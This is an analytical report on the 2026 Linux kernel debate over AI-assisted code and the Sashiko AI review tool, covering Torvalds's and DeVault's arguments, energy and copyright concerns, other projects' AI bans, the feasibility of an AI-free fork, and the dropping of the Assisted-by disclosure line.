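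A Slashdot commenter said that people don't stay diligent after using LLMs for a long time, and feared that overconfident users would miss a well-hidden back door. Another commenter described a company where AI tools reviewed code that AI tools had written. If every human reviewer relies on the same popular LLM, several approvals may reflect only that LLM's assessment of its own output.

This could happen in the kernel if a contributor wrote a patch with Gemini and Sashiko then reviewed it with Gemini. Suppose an LLM gets a locking rule wrong in 10% of the patches where the rule matters. Two reviewers with that error rate whose mistakes were independent would both be wrong in only 1% of those patches, but two copies of the same LLM might both be wrong in nearly 10%. Using several different models reduces this risk, though models trained on much the same public code probably share some mistakes.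 A person who knows the subsystem is a more independent check.

Jarkko Sakkinen, a kernel maintainer, had set a much stricter standard before the July post. He wrote that if a leading LLM introduced a kernel bug even 0.1% of the time, that was 0.1% too much. No human programmer could meet that standard, so it can't by itself be a reason to prefer people. He made a better point when he said that checking and testing an LLM's code was not at all the same as the "quality time" he spent browsing the kernel's source. Developers learn how the kernel works by reading its code, and they may do less of that if an LLM writes the patch and they only approve it.

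### DeVault on politics

DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, published his essay *AI in Linux* on 23 July. He called Torvalds's appeal to technical merit "disingenuous and hypocritical" because, in his view, Linux is already a political project.

DeVault's first example was the kernel's licence. He accepted that the GPLv2 has technical benefits, since it pushes companies to share their drivers. But its purpose is to influence other people's behaviour and put the kernel's interests ahead of theirs, which he considered political. A defender of Torvalds could answer that he is just sharing his code in exchange for improvements. That explains why Torvalds chose the licence, but a rule about what companies must share is political even if the person who wrote it mainly wanted better drivers.

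DeVault is right that Torvalds has argued about licences on ethical grounds, but the dispute over version 3 of the GPL, which the Free Software Foundation published in 2007, is better evidence of this. The new licence requires makers of many consumer devices to let owners install modified versions of the software. Torvalds refused to move the kernel to it, partly because thousands of people owned parts of the code and might all have had to agree. He also objected on principle to the licence setting conditions on hardware design, and at a Debian conference in 2014 he called the foundation's conduct over the change immoral.

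Torvalds could reply that he was being consistent. In 2007 he wouldn't use the kernel's licence to impose the foundation's ethics on device makers, and in July 2026 he wouldn't let Pinchart impose his own ethics on other developers. This position is coherent, but it is itself an ethical view about who may tell others what to do, so it can't justify his stricter claim that only technical reasons count as reasons.

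DeVault also mentioned bcachefs, a file system that Torvalds removed from the kernel in 2025 after repeated quarrels with its main developer, often over changes submitted too late in the release cycle. DeVault considered the code technically excellent but its handling socially and politically poor. The example shows that good code isn't enough to stay in Linux. But late changes can break things, so rules against them have a technical purpose, and the removal doesn't quite show that Torvalds ignored technical merit.

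DeVault did not think the invitation to fork was serious, and concluded that people were right to petition the existing project instead. He also argued that contributors could no longer keep AI out of their own work just by not using it. In July this was true on only some mailing lists, so his phrase "growing expectation" is fair.

### Hardware, energy and legitimacy

DeVault was willing to believe that Sashiko gives good advice. He objected that Torvalds had left costs to other people out of the calculation.

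He began with the price of hardware, writing that a better patch is not much use to people who can no longer afford a computer to run it on. Good evidence supports the claim that AI has affected consumer hardware. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron, citing demand from AI data centres, announced that it would stop selling its Crucial memory and drives to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. But Sashiko accounts for a tiny part of that demand, and Linux runs well on old machines, which slightly reduces the effect on its users.

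DeVault called the AI build-out "by far the fastest growing energy consumer in the world". According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use had been growing by about 12% a year, far faster than total demand. But the agency expected them to account for only about a tenth of the growth in demand up to 2030, less than industrial motors, air conditioning or electric vehicles. DeVault was right that growth was rapid, but "by far" is doubtful. However, companies have expanded their building plans since that forecast. He was also largely right about fossil fuels, which supplied more than half of data centres' electricity.

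His figure for heat deaths is harder to check. He wrote that temperatures above 50°C in India were causing tens of thousands of deaths. Indian weather stations have recorded such temperatures in several different years. India's official crime and accident statistics usually list several hundred to about 2,000 heatstroke deaths a year, but such counts miss many deaths in which heat played a part, so the true number could be far higher.

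DeVault asked how many tons of carbon dioxide, or litres of fresh water, would be tolerable in exchange for a better code review. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Gushchin put an average Sashiko review at 3.5 million tokens. If a typical prompt and its answer total about 1,000 tokens, one review is very roughly equivalent to 3,500 prompts.

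| | One review | 13,000 reviews (a 2019-sized release) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.84 kWh | about 11,000 kWh |
| Water | 0.9 litres | about 12,000 litres |
| Carbon dioxide | 105 grams | about 1.4 tonnes |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Sashiko mostly reads text, which takes less energy than writing it, but it uses a larger model than many app users do. Google's carbon figure also counts its clean energy purchases and leaves out training the model. Authors often post several versions of a patch, too. Even so, the electricity for one review would run a room air conditioner for about an hour. If a review prevents a serious bug in software that runs on billions of devices, it seems worth the electricity.

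DeVault argued that Linux was lending its influence to AI companies, and that their executives and lobbyists would cite Torvalds's support in boardrooms and in meetings with governments. This point about legitimacy doesn't depend on how much power Sashiko uses. DeVault illustrated it with a photograph of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other technology leaders at Donald Trump's inauguration.

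The press coverage makes this more believable. Torvalds was replying in a thread about a review tool, and within days many outlets had turned his words into an endorsement of AI-written code. A company that sells coding assistants could quote him unchanged in an advertisement. But Torvalds has also publicly mocked the industry's marketing for years, and critics can quote that too. He might also reply that keeping quiet about a tool he finds useful because of who would benefit would mean deciding a technical question on political grounds. DeVault would probably agree that it would, and say that Torvalds should decide it on those grounds.

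### The conflict-of-interest charge

Giacomo Tesio had said on the mailing list that Torvalds served his employers' interests, and other people said the same elsewhere. A Slashdot commenter wrote that five of the Linux Foundation's top funders were "hawking LLMs". A Tom's Hardware reader named Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and assumed that "they've had a word". Windows Central disagreed, writing that Torvalds, unlike Microsoft, had no business interests to push.

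Both sides overstated their case. Torvalds's employer, the Linux Foundation, does have a financial interest in the success of AI. It is a trade association, so its job is to serve its members' common business interests. Microsoft became a platinum member, the top tier, in 2016, followed by Google in 2018 and Meta (then Facebook) in 2020. Platinum members have long paid $500,000 a year, and each can appoint a director to the board. In December 2025 the foundation also launched the Agentic AI Foundation, whose founding projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block.

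These companies also pay for work that has little to do with AI. The Linux Foundation (2026) listed Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the first platinum members of its React Foundation, which looks after a popular tool for building web pages. Membership is evidence that a company has money and a voice in the organization, but not that anyone asked Torvalds to write the July message or that he would have obeyed.

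One Slashdot commenter suggested a less personal version of the charge: Torvalds might worry that Linux couldn't survive if its biggest funders left. This is possible but not very likely. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon run enormous numbers of Linux machines, including the ones that train and run their LLMs, and would need people to maintain the kernel whatever Torvalds thought of AI. Most of their support for the kernel also comes through the salaries of their own developers, who don't all agree with their employers' marketing. In January, Stoakes, whom PC Gamer identified as an Oracle engineer, argued that LLMs were not just another tool, although Oracle was selling computing power to AI companies.

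The charge came up again in August, when the networking maintainers thanked Meta for paying for AI reviews. David Gerard, a writer who is very critical of AI, answered with a comic verse about people who don't need a bribe to misbehave. One reply compared the arrangement to a protection racket in which AI companies cause a flood of bad patches and then supply the remedy. AI companies do benefit from both the patches and the remedy, but the person who sends a careless patch usually isn't acting for Meta, and overwhelmed maintainers have good reason to accept help. The gift gives Meta some influence, which would be easier to resist if several companies paid or if maintainers could switch to an open model.

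### The copyright objection

The copyright objection is about AI-written code and hardly applies to reviews. According to a summary by the Linux company Red Hat, cited in Virtualization Review, some open-source developers regard LLMs as "plagiarism machines" or a means of "copyright laundering". They worry that an LLM might reproduce somebody's code without its licence, and that the contributor would then unknowingly add it to the kernel.

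A month before Torvalds's post, a member of the public had raised concerns with kernel developers about the licensing of LLM-generated code. In *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, Ellie (2026) doubted a theory she had heard, that kernel developers used LLMs mainly for low-risk work such as adapting existing fixes to older versions. Her reasons were that the rules on coding assistants didn't limit contributors to such work and that press reports suggested they were also generating new code. She added that LLMs sometimes copy their training data without being asked to. In her view, the kernel was taking in snippets "from unknown sources of unknown licensing at an increasing rate". She didn't know whether this was legally safe, and feared the precedent even if it was.

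The kernel project deals with copied code by requiring a person to review and sign off on submissions. This makes somebody responsible for copied code but doesn't help anyone find it, as Michal Hocko's question in 2025 had already shown.

Ts'o gave another answer in February, when Debian's developers were debating a resolution on AI-assisted contributions. He thought people were holding LLMs to "a much higher standard" than humans, since students also learn from code that other people own. He also thought it impractical to train an LLM only on free software under compatible licences, because it needs a great deal of ordinary text to understand English instructions, and that text includes mailing-list archives in which the licence of a code fragment is often unclear. Someone replying on the same list agreed about the archives and acknowledged that Debian had no clear licence for its own, but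 pointed out that large public-domain collections of English text exist.

The comparison with students answers the claim that learning from code is itself a violation. It is a weaker answer to objections about verbatim copying, which can infringe copyright whether a person or an LLM does it. A programmer can often remember having seen a similar function and check where it came from, while somebody who accepts an LLM's output has no such memory.

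Copyright could be a problem in the United States as well as in Europe, though a Slashdot commenter thought it could be one only in Europe. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, which gives some support to the worry about Europe. US law also forbids copying protected code, and American courts were still working out how that law applies to LLMs.

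Generated code may also have no copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't make the user the author of the output, though copyright can protect a person's edits and arrangement. If a purely generated function in the kernel has no copyright, people could reuse it without following the GPL. The kernel as a whole would stay protected, because people wrote nearly all of it. The practical danger is probably that a company sued for violating the GPL could search the kernel's history for Assisted-by lines and argue that nobody owned those parts.

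GCC's steering committee took the legal uncertainty more seriously. On 29 July, two weeks after Torvalds's post, it announced that the compiler project would decline "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM-generated content. According to lechynte (2026), in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, the threshold is roughly 15 lines of code or text, where copyright begins to matter under GNU's guidelines. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers may accept smaller contributions if the author clearly marks them, and may accept LLM-generated test cases of any size. The committee planned to review the policy in early 2027, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

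A kernel rule like GCC's would have allowed an LLM to write Linmao Li's two tiny corrections to the Renesas camera driver, but not the 6,077-line series that added the driver. It would keep most of the benefit of LLMs for small bug fixes while limiting how much unowned or copied code got in. But it would be as hard to enforce as any other ban, and a contributor could split a long generated patch into short ones. GCC's rule is therefore mainly useful for telling honest contributors what the project wants, which Torvalds had said was also the purpose of kernel documentation.

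### BitKeeper

Both sides cited BitKeeper, the proprietary program that Torvalds and many other kernel developers used to manage the source code from 2002 to 2005. Its maker, BitMover, let them use it for free but barred them from working on competing tools. Some developers objected to depending on a closed program. In April 2005, after Andrew Tridgell began writing free software that could communicate with BitKeeper, BitMover announced the end of the free version. Torvalds wrote a replacement, Git, which most of the world's programmers now use, and within about two months he used it to manage a kernel release.

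A critic of the July post wrote on Slashdot, "This is Bitkeeper all over again," and said that Torvalds's earlier pragmatic choice of BitKeeper had locked many developers out until he had to build Git. The lockout claim is exaggerated, because developers who refused to use BitKeeper could still send patches by email, though they had less convenient access to the project's history.

Supporters drew the opposite lesson from BitKeeper. One asked what better alternative had existed in 2002. Another argued that kernel developers had benefited from BitKeeper while it was available, and that Torvalds had correctly judged how quickly they could move on from it. Torvalds had taken much the same view of AI tools when he dismissed the BitKeeper comparison at the December summit.

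Sashiko is safer than BitKeeper in one respect. BitKeeper stored the project's history in its own format, while Sashiko is open source, works with several companies' LLMs, and stores nothing that developers need to build the kernel. If Google withdrew its support, developers could still merge patches the next day.

But the lost service would be harder to replace. Torvalds could write the first version of Git in a couple of weeks because it was a fairly small program and he knew what he wanted from it. No kernel developer could train a leading LLM in that time, so they would need another sponsor or a good enough open model. Corbet had warned in March that the generosity would probably end. He recalled that Google once gave kernel developers free Nexus One phones, but they now have to buy their own. He hoped that developers would not have let their ability to do reviews "atrophy entirely" by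 then.

That risk depends on what reviewers do while the service is free, which developers could measure. According to Mike Rapoport's count, the share of memory management commits with no human review or approval had fallen to 13% by version 6.19, before Sashiko launched. If that share rose again as AI reviews became routine, the BitKeeper comparison would look much stronger.

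## Forking Linux or joining a project that bans AI

Torvalds told anyone who wanted an anti-AI Linux to fork it or walk away. Those who leave could join one of the many projects that restrict AI. But these projects' rules differ a lot, and most wouldn't protect a developer from the kind of unchecked AI review that Laurent Pinchart objected to in July.

### Projects that restrict AI

Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users mostly compile their own software, was one of the first projects to ban AI contributions. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, as Michał Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*. The reasons were copyright, quality and ethics, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. Górny accepted that LLMs could help people who knew what they were doing, but he didn't trust that every contributor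 did. His ethical objections included wasted energy, the treatment of IT workers, and spam. The council kept the option to reconsider if someone found a tool without these problems.

The ban covers what people contribute to Gentoo, such as its build instructions. Gentoo's users still run the Linux kernel, including its AI-assisted patches.

NetBSD, an operating system with its own kernel, added a rule to its commit guidelines a month later. NetBSD's *misc/58260* (2024), a message of 15 May, gives the new wording. Developers already had to check the licence of any code they hadn't written, and could not commit "tainted" code. NetBSD now presumes that LLM-generated code is tainted, and requires written approval from core, the group in charge of the project, before anyone commits it. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) attributes the rule to licensing concerns. The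 rule covers commits, so a NetBSD developer could still ask an LLM to review a patch.

QEMU, the hardware emulator that David Hildenbrand mentioned in the kernel's 2025 debate, adopted its ban in June of that year. Under its *Code provenance* policy, QEMU declines any contribution that its developers know or suspect includes AI-generated content. QEMU uses the same certificate of origin as the kernel, but its developers couldn't see how anyone could honestly sign it for code whose copyright status is unclear, while kernel developers let the submitter take the risk. The policy explicitly allows AI for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as none of the output ends up in the contribution.

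In late May, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to relax QEMU's ban by allowing AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which is close to the limit that GCC chose in July. Larger contributions would need a maintainer's agreement. He argued that projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that QEMU could easily remove small changes if problems arose. Peter Maydell objected to the exception for larger contributions, asking why one maintainer should be able to waive the limit if its aim was to reduce how much code QEMU might have to remove later. He was also unenthusiastic about AI-written documentation, because code at least has to compile and pass tests.

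Zig, a programming language, has the strictest of these rules. In April 2026 they banned LLMs for bug reports, patches and comments, as Willison noted. By July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* also banned using an LLM to find bugs, correct spelling or brainstorm, and talking about chatbots in the project's official spaces. Zig's developers say they review patches mainly to help new contributors become trusted and prolific, according to the explanation quoted in De Deyne (2026), *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy*. Reviewing a patch that an LLM wrote doesn't teach anyone. Pinchart made a similar point in May when he defended inexperienced human reviewers.

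Of these four, only Zig clearly excludes something like Sashiko, and only NetBSD develops a kernel. A kernel developer who wants to avoid both AI-written code and AI reviews therefore has no obvious project to join. Even NetBSD adapts much of its graphics code from Linux. In October 2026 Dave Airlie, who maintains that part of Linux, guessed that about 90% of kernel contributors now use LLMs. NetBSD's developers may have to decide what to do about this the next time they update their copy of the graphics code.

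### How common the bans are

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, was last extended in June. It covers 87 organizations, from large foundations to single projects, and found formal AI policies at 72. Most of those policies permit AI-assisted contributions, under widely varying conditions. Early bans were concentrated in low-level software such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU. RedMonk found that bans had since spread to desktop programs such as GIMP, the game OpenTTD, the code-hosting software Forgejo, and Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's recent Macs. Policies cited contribution quality and the burden on reviewers as reasons more often than copyright.

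The survey probably makes AI policies look more common than they are, because it started with 32 organizations and grew partly through readers reporting policies they knew of. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) started from the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, dropped those that weren't software, and found explicit rules on AI contributions in only 37. Following links from those projects to others brought the total to 67.

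Yang and colleagues sorted the 67 into three groups by general approach. Some prohibit AI contributions, some allow them within set limits and hold the contributor accountable, and some just insist on their existing quality standards. The kernel's January guidelines fit the second group, while Torvalds's view is closer to the third. "Anti-AI" fairly describes Zig and perhaps Gentoo, but it fits NetBSD and QEMU less well because their rules are mainly about where code comes from.

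### Where an AI-free fork would start

Developers who would rather stay with Linux could copy it and keep AI out of the copy. The version they start from would depend on what they want to exclude. Sasha Levin's LLM-written patch, which surprised other developers in 2025, went into version 6.15. But Torvalds suspected in 2023 that people were already submitting some AI-written code, and nobody can now identify it. Cautious developers might therefore start from a version released before AI coding tools became available.

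| What the fork wants to exclude | Last mainline version before it | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's patch and later patches known to be LLM-written | 6.14 | March 2025 |
| Code that somebody might have written with ChatGPT | 6.0 | October 2022 |
| Code that somebody might have written with GitHub Copilot | 5.13 | June 2021 |

Neural networks have helped choose fixes for the stable kernels since 2018. According to Ted Ts'o, whom LWN quoted, a fork that strictly banned AI would therefore have to start from the kernel in Debian 8. That kernel, version 3.16, was released in August 2014 and lacks drivers for most hardware made since.

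Ts'o's argument works against the people he was answering, who complained about "AI slop" without saying what they meant by AI. It is much weaker against a ban on AI-written code. People wrote the patches that those early networks selected, and the selections affected only the stable kernels, not the mainline. A fork could reasonably object to generated code but not to how somebody found an old fix.

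Even that narrower rule leaves some cases unclear, because authors often revise their patches in response to Sashiko's reviews. A person may type every line of a patch but add one of them because Sashiko pointed out a leak. Someone who objects only to AI-written code could accept that patch, but someone who objects to any use of LLMs in kernel work probably couldn't.

### Telling which changes involve AI

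A fork that starts from an old version will soon need newer code, and its developers will want to know which changes are free of AI. The Assisted-by line was the obvious thing to search for. *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (Linux Stans, 2026) reports that LWN counted a record 18,533 changes in the 7.3 cycle up to its seventh release candidate, and that 1,884 of them (about 10%) had the line.

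Nobody thinks 10% is the true share. Airlie's guess of 90% is about people, many of whom may use an LLM only occasionally, so it doesn't give the share of changes either. Suppose half the changes in 7.3 involved an LLM. A fork that left out the 1,884 labelled changes would keep 16,649, and about 44% of those would still be AI-assisted. Leaving out the labelled changes would also break any later patch that depended on them.

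In the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* discussion of July 2026, a developer said he had set up his tools to automatically strip the lines that label patches as LLM-assisted, which should keep them out of the networking history. He added that the patches that most need the label come from inexperienced people who simply trust an LLM's output, and that these people tend not to add it. Another participant noted that without a label there is no definite proof that an LLM was used. In October kernel developers agreed to drop the line. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complained that nobody could then easily tell whether an LLM had introduced a defect.

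The fork could ask its own contributors to promise that they hadn't used AI, roughly as Gentoo and Zig do. This can work in a small community where people know each other, but it doesn't help with code from the mainline, whose contributors never made the promise.

### Security fixes and people

An LLM might find a serious security hole in code that an AI-free fork shares with the mainline kernel. Once a mainline developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to work out how to break into machines that don't have it. If the fork refuses the fix because AI found the bug, its users remain exposed to a publicly known hole.

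A more sensible fork would accept the information and have a person write a new fix. For a complicated bug, this could take days. For a missing check, it might take minutes, but there may be only one reasonable way to write the line, in which case the fork would end up with the same code the LLM produced. Rewriting it would then have little practical purpose, though it might matter to someone who objects on grounds of conscience.

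The stable kernels also take in what LWN describes as a massive number of mainline patches. Version 5.10 alone had received roughly 30,000 by 2025. Somebody has to select these patches, adapt them to the older code and test them. Levin turned to LLMs partly to help with this work, which an AI-free fork would have to do by hand.

An AI-free fork would also need far more developers than it is likely to attract. The kernel documentation gives an outdated figure of about 2,000 contributors a year, and by 2025 a single release had about that many. If 20 full-time developers wanted to read every change in 7.3 before taking it into their fork, each would have to read about 100 changes a week and would have no time to write anything. In March, during a discussion of whether someone could use an LLM to rewrite the whole kernel under a different licence, Dave Hansen argued in *LLM based rewrites* (2026)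 that the result would effectively be a big fork with almost nobody to work on it. An AI-free fork would have the same shortage, though it would start with better code.

LLMs may be making forks easier for people willing to use them. LWN's account of the October summit, which LPAR quotes, mentions concern about companies that use LLMs to maintain private kernels.

Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, already keeps its own fork of Zig and relies heavily on AI. Its developers made Bun compile four times faster, but Willison reported that, because of Zig's ban on AI, they don't plan to offer the change to Zig. They can still take any code from Zig, since they don't object to handwritten code. The developers of an AI-free Linux fork would be in a much worse position, because they would have to check everything they took from the mainline for AI-written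 code.

### Whether Linux can be forked at all

DeVault wrote that "for all practical purposes, Linux cannot be forked". He cited the project's size, the knowledge its contributors have built up, the speed of change, and the money and staff needed to maintain even a fraction of the code independently. He also argued that several of the kernel's policies are meant to make this as hard as possible. His examples were the GPL, "GPL-only symbols", and the unstable interfaces between parts of the kernel.

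The interfaces are his best example. Kernel developers try hard not to break ordinary programs, but they don't promise to keep functions inside the kernel stable. Suppose a developer adds an argument to a function that 200 drivers call. That developer normally updates all 200, so the mainline continues to work, but a fork that started a year earlier still has the old function. When mainline developers later fix a bug in one of those drivers, the fix may not compile in the fork until somebody adapts it. After a few years of such changes, the two versions of the driver may differ so much that the fix is useful mainly as a description of the bug.

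The kernel's documentation mostly gives a different reason for this policy, which is that developers can fix a bad interface without keeping the old one working forever. It also pushes companies to put their drivers in the mainline. Whatever the motive, maintaining an independent fork takes more work every year.

The other two examples are weaker. GPL-only symbols are functions that an add-on module may use only if it declares a compatible licence, so they obstruct closed drivers but not a fork under the GPL. The GPL itself lets a fork copy every later improvement from the mainline, and it mainly hinders companies that want to keep their changes private.

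Taken literally, DeVault's claim is also too strong, because modified versions of Linux have lasted for many years. The closest precedent for a fork on ethical grounds is Linux-libre, which a handful of free-software activists have maintained since 2008. It removes proprietary firmware that comes without source code. Its maintainers can keep up because they take almost everything else from each new mainline release. Scripts can also find and remove most of what they object to, but nobody could write a reliable script of that kind for AI-assisted code.

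Companies also keep their own versions of the kernel. Red Hat built Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 on kernel 4.18, from 2018. It plans to support the release until 2029 and pays engineers to backport fixes and features from newer kernels. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a group of industrial companies that includes Siemens and Toshiba, has maintained version 4.4 since 2017 for equipment such as power plants and railways. Asahi Linux bans AI contributions and has its own kernel with support for Apple hardware, but it regularly brings in new mainline code, including any that LLMs helped write.

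All of these depend on the mainline for most of their new code and fixes. DeVault is therefore right about a fork that develops independently, but wrong about one that keeps taking code from the mainline. An AI-free fork would have to develop independently. The most realistic version might be a frozen kernel for a few machines, with a small team writing the security fixes. That could suit a hobbyist or the maker of a simple appliance, but hardly anyone who wants to buy a new laptop next year.

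### What followed the July post

No AI-free fork of Linux seems to have appeared by early December. Pinchart was still on the kernel mailing list on 13 October, arguing with Torvalds about AI disclosure. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he thought the project should state its expectations of contributors even if some would ignore them.

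Some people may have left without saying so. Version 7.3, the first whose development began after the July post, had a record number of changes, so contributions as a whole didn't collapse. But a few heavy LLM users could easily submit enough patches to make up for several people who stopped. Many contributors also send one or two patches and never return, so it would be hard to tell who had left because of Torvalds.

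Objectors can legally fork Linux without Torvalds's permission, and he can't take the code back. But this freedom gives them limited bargaining power, because a threat to fork works only if enough active developers would join. When most of the active developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, moved to a fork called io.js in 2014, they got a new governing structure, and the two projects reunited the next year. In 2026, Node.js developers argued about AI after a member of the project's steering committee submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code. This time, more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban, Yang and colleagues report.

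A petition is unlikely to change Torvalds's mind, but an objector who reviews many patches has more leverage. David Hildenbrand alone had handled about a fifth of the reviewed memory management changes that Lorenzo Stoakes counted in March, and a subsystem's maintainers would notice the loss of such a reviewer within weeks. This leverage comes from the shortage of reviewers, not from the licence. It would shrink if maintainers came to trust Sashiko enough to manage without those reviewers.

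## AI review in the kernel from August to December 2026

On 17 July, three days after Torvalds's first message, Miquel Raynal submitted the change that would make Sashiko email its reviews of flash memory patches. When Raynal suggested this in June, one colleague agreed as long as Sashiko remained a tool. Pratyush Yadav told Raynal that he used it a lot and that it caught bugs people find very hard to see. The developers treated the arrangement as an experiment and left anyone free to reopen the decision.

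At first Sashiko sent its emails only to the maintainers, who copied the important comments into their own replies. The flash memory developers were in effect testing something close to the triage that Laurent Pinchart had requested for the media list.

### The flash memory list gives up triage

On 25 August, after nearly six weeks, Raynal wrote that he was "partially satisfied". He called Sashiko "worth enabling for sure" and considered most of its findings correct.

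Besides the time he spent checking and copying comments, he complained about receiving reviews of patches that nobody had sent him, such as changes to the flash file system JFFS2. He proposed that Sashiko send each review to the author and everyone else who received the patch, which would solve both problems.

It wouldn't make old bugs less prominent or give anyone a way to correct Sashiko when it reported a bug that didn't exist. Patch authors would have to deal with both problems themselves. An author might refute a false report and then see it again in the review of the next version.

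Michael Walle had wanted the maintainers-only arrangement in July because he feared that authors would act on bad advice, but he accepted Raynal's change within an hour. He wrote, "Let's see how patch submitters will react." Takahiro Kuwano of the chip maker Infineon also told Raynal he was fine with it. The three agreed to end triage, but it is unclear whether or when the new settings took effect.

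This supports Roman Gushchin's objection to triage, and nobody in this group was trying to keep AI out of the kernel. But Raynal gave impressions rather than counts, and a subsystem with an error rate as high as the 80–90% Krzysztof Kozlowski estimated might reasonably keep triage. The patch authors, whom triage was meant to protect, did not take part in this exchange.

### The media list and other subsystems

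On 1 August, LINUX.ORG.RU described the connection between Patchwork and Sashiko only as a possibility. It is not known whether the media maintainers later made that connection, or whether they adopted, changed or dropped Pinchart's condition.

Sashiko was running on "many" of the kernel's mailing lists by October, according to Tabba's conference proposal. It is unclear how many lists that was, how many commits credited Sashiko by then, or which models its public service was using at the end of the year.

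Tabba liked Sashiko enough to contribute code to it, but he warned that too many invented bugs would "get the tool ignored". He cited Marc Zyngier, a maintainer of KVM for Arm processors, who had complained about AI agents that get "creative about specifications". Tabba offered to be the first official owner of a set of prompts, the one for KVM on Arm, if developers at the Prague conference agreed to move the prompts into the kernel tree. The programme listed his talk as "Not scheduled", so the discussion may not have happened.

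Posch reported that the Meta funding Jakub Kicinski announced in August covered writing and editing commit messages as well as reviews. For reviews, developers ran several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

How well this works depends on how developers combine the results. Suppose two LLMs each independently find half of the real bugs in a set of patches. If developers kept only the findings that both LLMs reported, they would remove many false alarms but keep only a quarter of the real bugs. They would probably keep more if the second LLM checked the first one's findings, since confirming a bug is usually easier than discovering it.

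### The Maintainers Summit and the Assisted-by line

At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, the main decision on AI was to stop requiring the Assisted-by line for code that LLMs help to write. Sasha Levin, who had written the rule less than a year before, sent a patch to remove it.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Levin wanted to remove the line because only about 10% of the changes in version 7.3 had it, many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman had earlier wanted to keep the line but now supported removing it. Levin's patch also removed support for the line from checkpatch, the script contributors run to check their patches.

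Even honest contributors had sometimes struggled to follow the rule. Ted Ts'o, whom Chehab quoted in a reply, had pointed out in July that some developers might be using unreleased LLMs whose names weren't public.

Nobody had merged Levin's patch as of 16 October, but by 5 November the documentation no longer included the requirement. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), overstated the change. According to LWN's account of the summit, which LPAR quotes, maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, but thought this information belonged in the cover letter rather than the permanent changelog. The guidelines on tool-generated content also remained in force.

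Disclosing LLM use in the email gives reviewers the information when they need it most, but it makes later research harder. Someone who wants to know whether an LLM wrote a faulty line has to find the original email. The public archives keep those emails, so the information is still available if the contributor disclosed it.

LPAR also raises the concern that the change would make the GPL unenforceable in the United States, because the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work. This concern is overstated, since human-written code, which is most of the kernel, stays protected by copyright either way.

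Pinchart objected to Levin's patch, arguing that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI use. In response, Torvalds called "don't use AI for X" idiotic and wrote that the kernel wasn't going to make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular purposes. He joked that, by that logic, developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code to prove that they understand their programs, and give up text editors to prove that they can write a good commit message without mistakes. He just expected kernel developers to "understand what they are doing".

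Torvalds's examples suggest that he was attacking the idea that contributors should do some things by hand to prove their understanding. The compiler comparison is weak because a compiler only translates a program, while an LLM can also write a convincing explanation of a patch that its author doesn't understand. A handwritten commit message therefore gives a reviewer some evidence that an LLM-written one doesn't. A better argument would have been that such rules are hard to enforce.

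These events left the questions about AI review unsettled. The October change didn't address whether authors had to answer Sashiko, and it didn't include the explicit policy on bots' review tags that Guenter Roeck had wanted in May.

### Torvalds tries an LLM on the kernel

Torvalds told the summit that he had first tried an LLM on the kernel only a week earlier, after spending several months learning about LLMs on a separate project. He had it revise an old patch, and the result made him unwilling to work without one. Rudra (2026) wrote in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that Torvalds had used AI in August to help fix a bug in an Intel graphics driver, which doesn't quite fit this account. Torvalds may have been counting only larger pieces of work.

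His new patches were meant to speed up a computer when many threads (tasks within a program) read the same file. The kernel keeps recently read data in an area of memory called the page cache. Each read normally adds one to a counter and subtracts one afterwards, so that the kernel doesn't reuse the memory too soon. With many threads, the processors spend much of their time competing to update the same counter. In Torvalds's version, the reader skips the counter, and the kernel waits briefly before reusing memory that has left the cache. This leaves slightly more memory idle.

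Torvalds tested this on his laptop with some security protections switched off. With eight threads, reads rose from about 10 million a second to between 30 and 33 million. He also saw a 23-fold improvement in a specially designed test, but said that "no real load" would benefit that much.

Under Torvalds's direction, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code and test programs, drafted the commit message, reviewed the code and listed known problems. On 13 October he posted the work as a series of ten patches. Reviewers then found a race condition and raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory. Torvalds passed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the same problem.

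This is only one series, and Torvalds presented it as unfinished work, but it shows why an LLM's review of its own code isn't enough, even when a programmer as experienced as Torvalds directs it. Ordinary review worked well here, catching the problems before the code reached the mainline.

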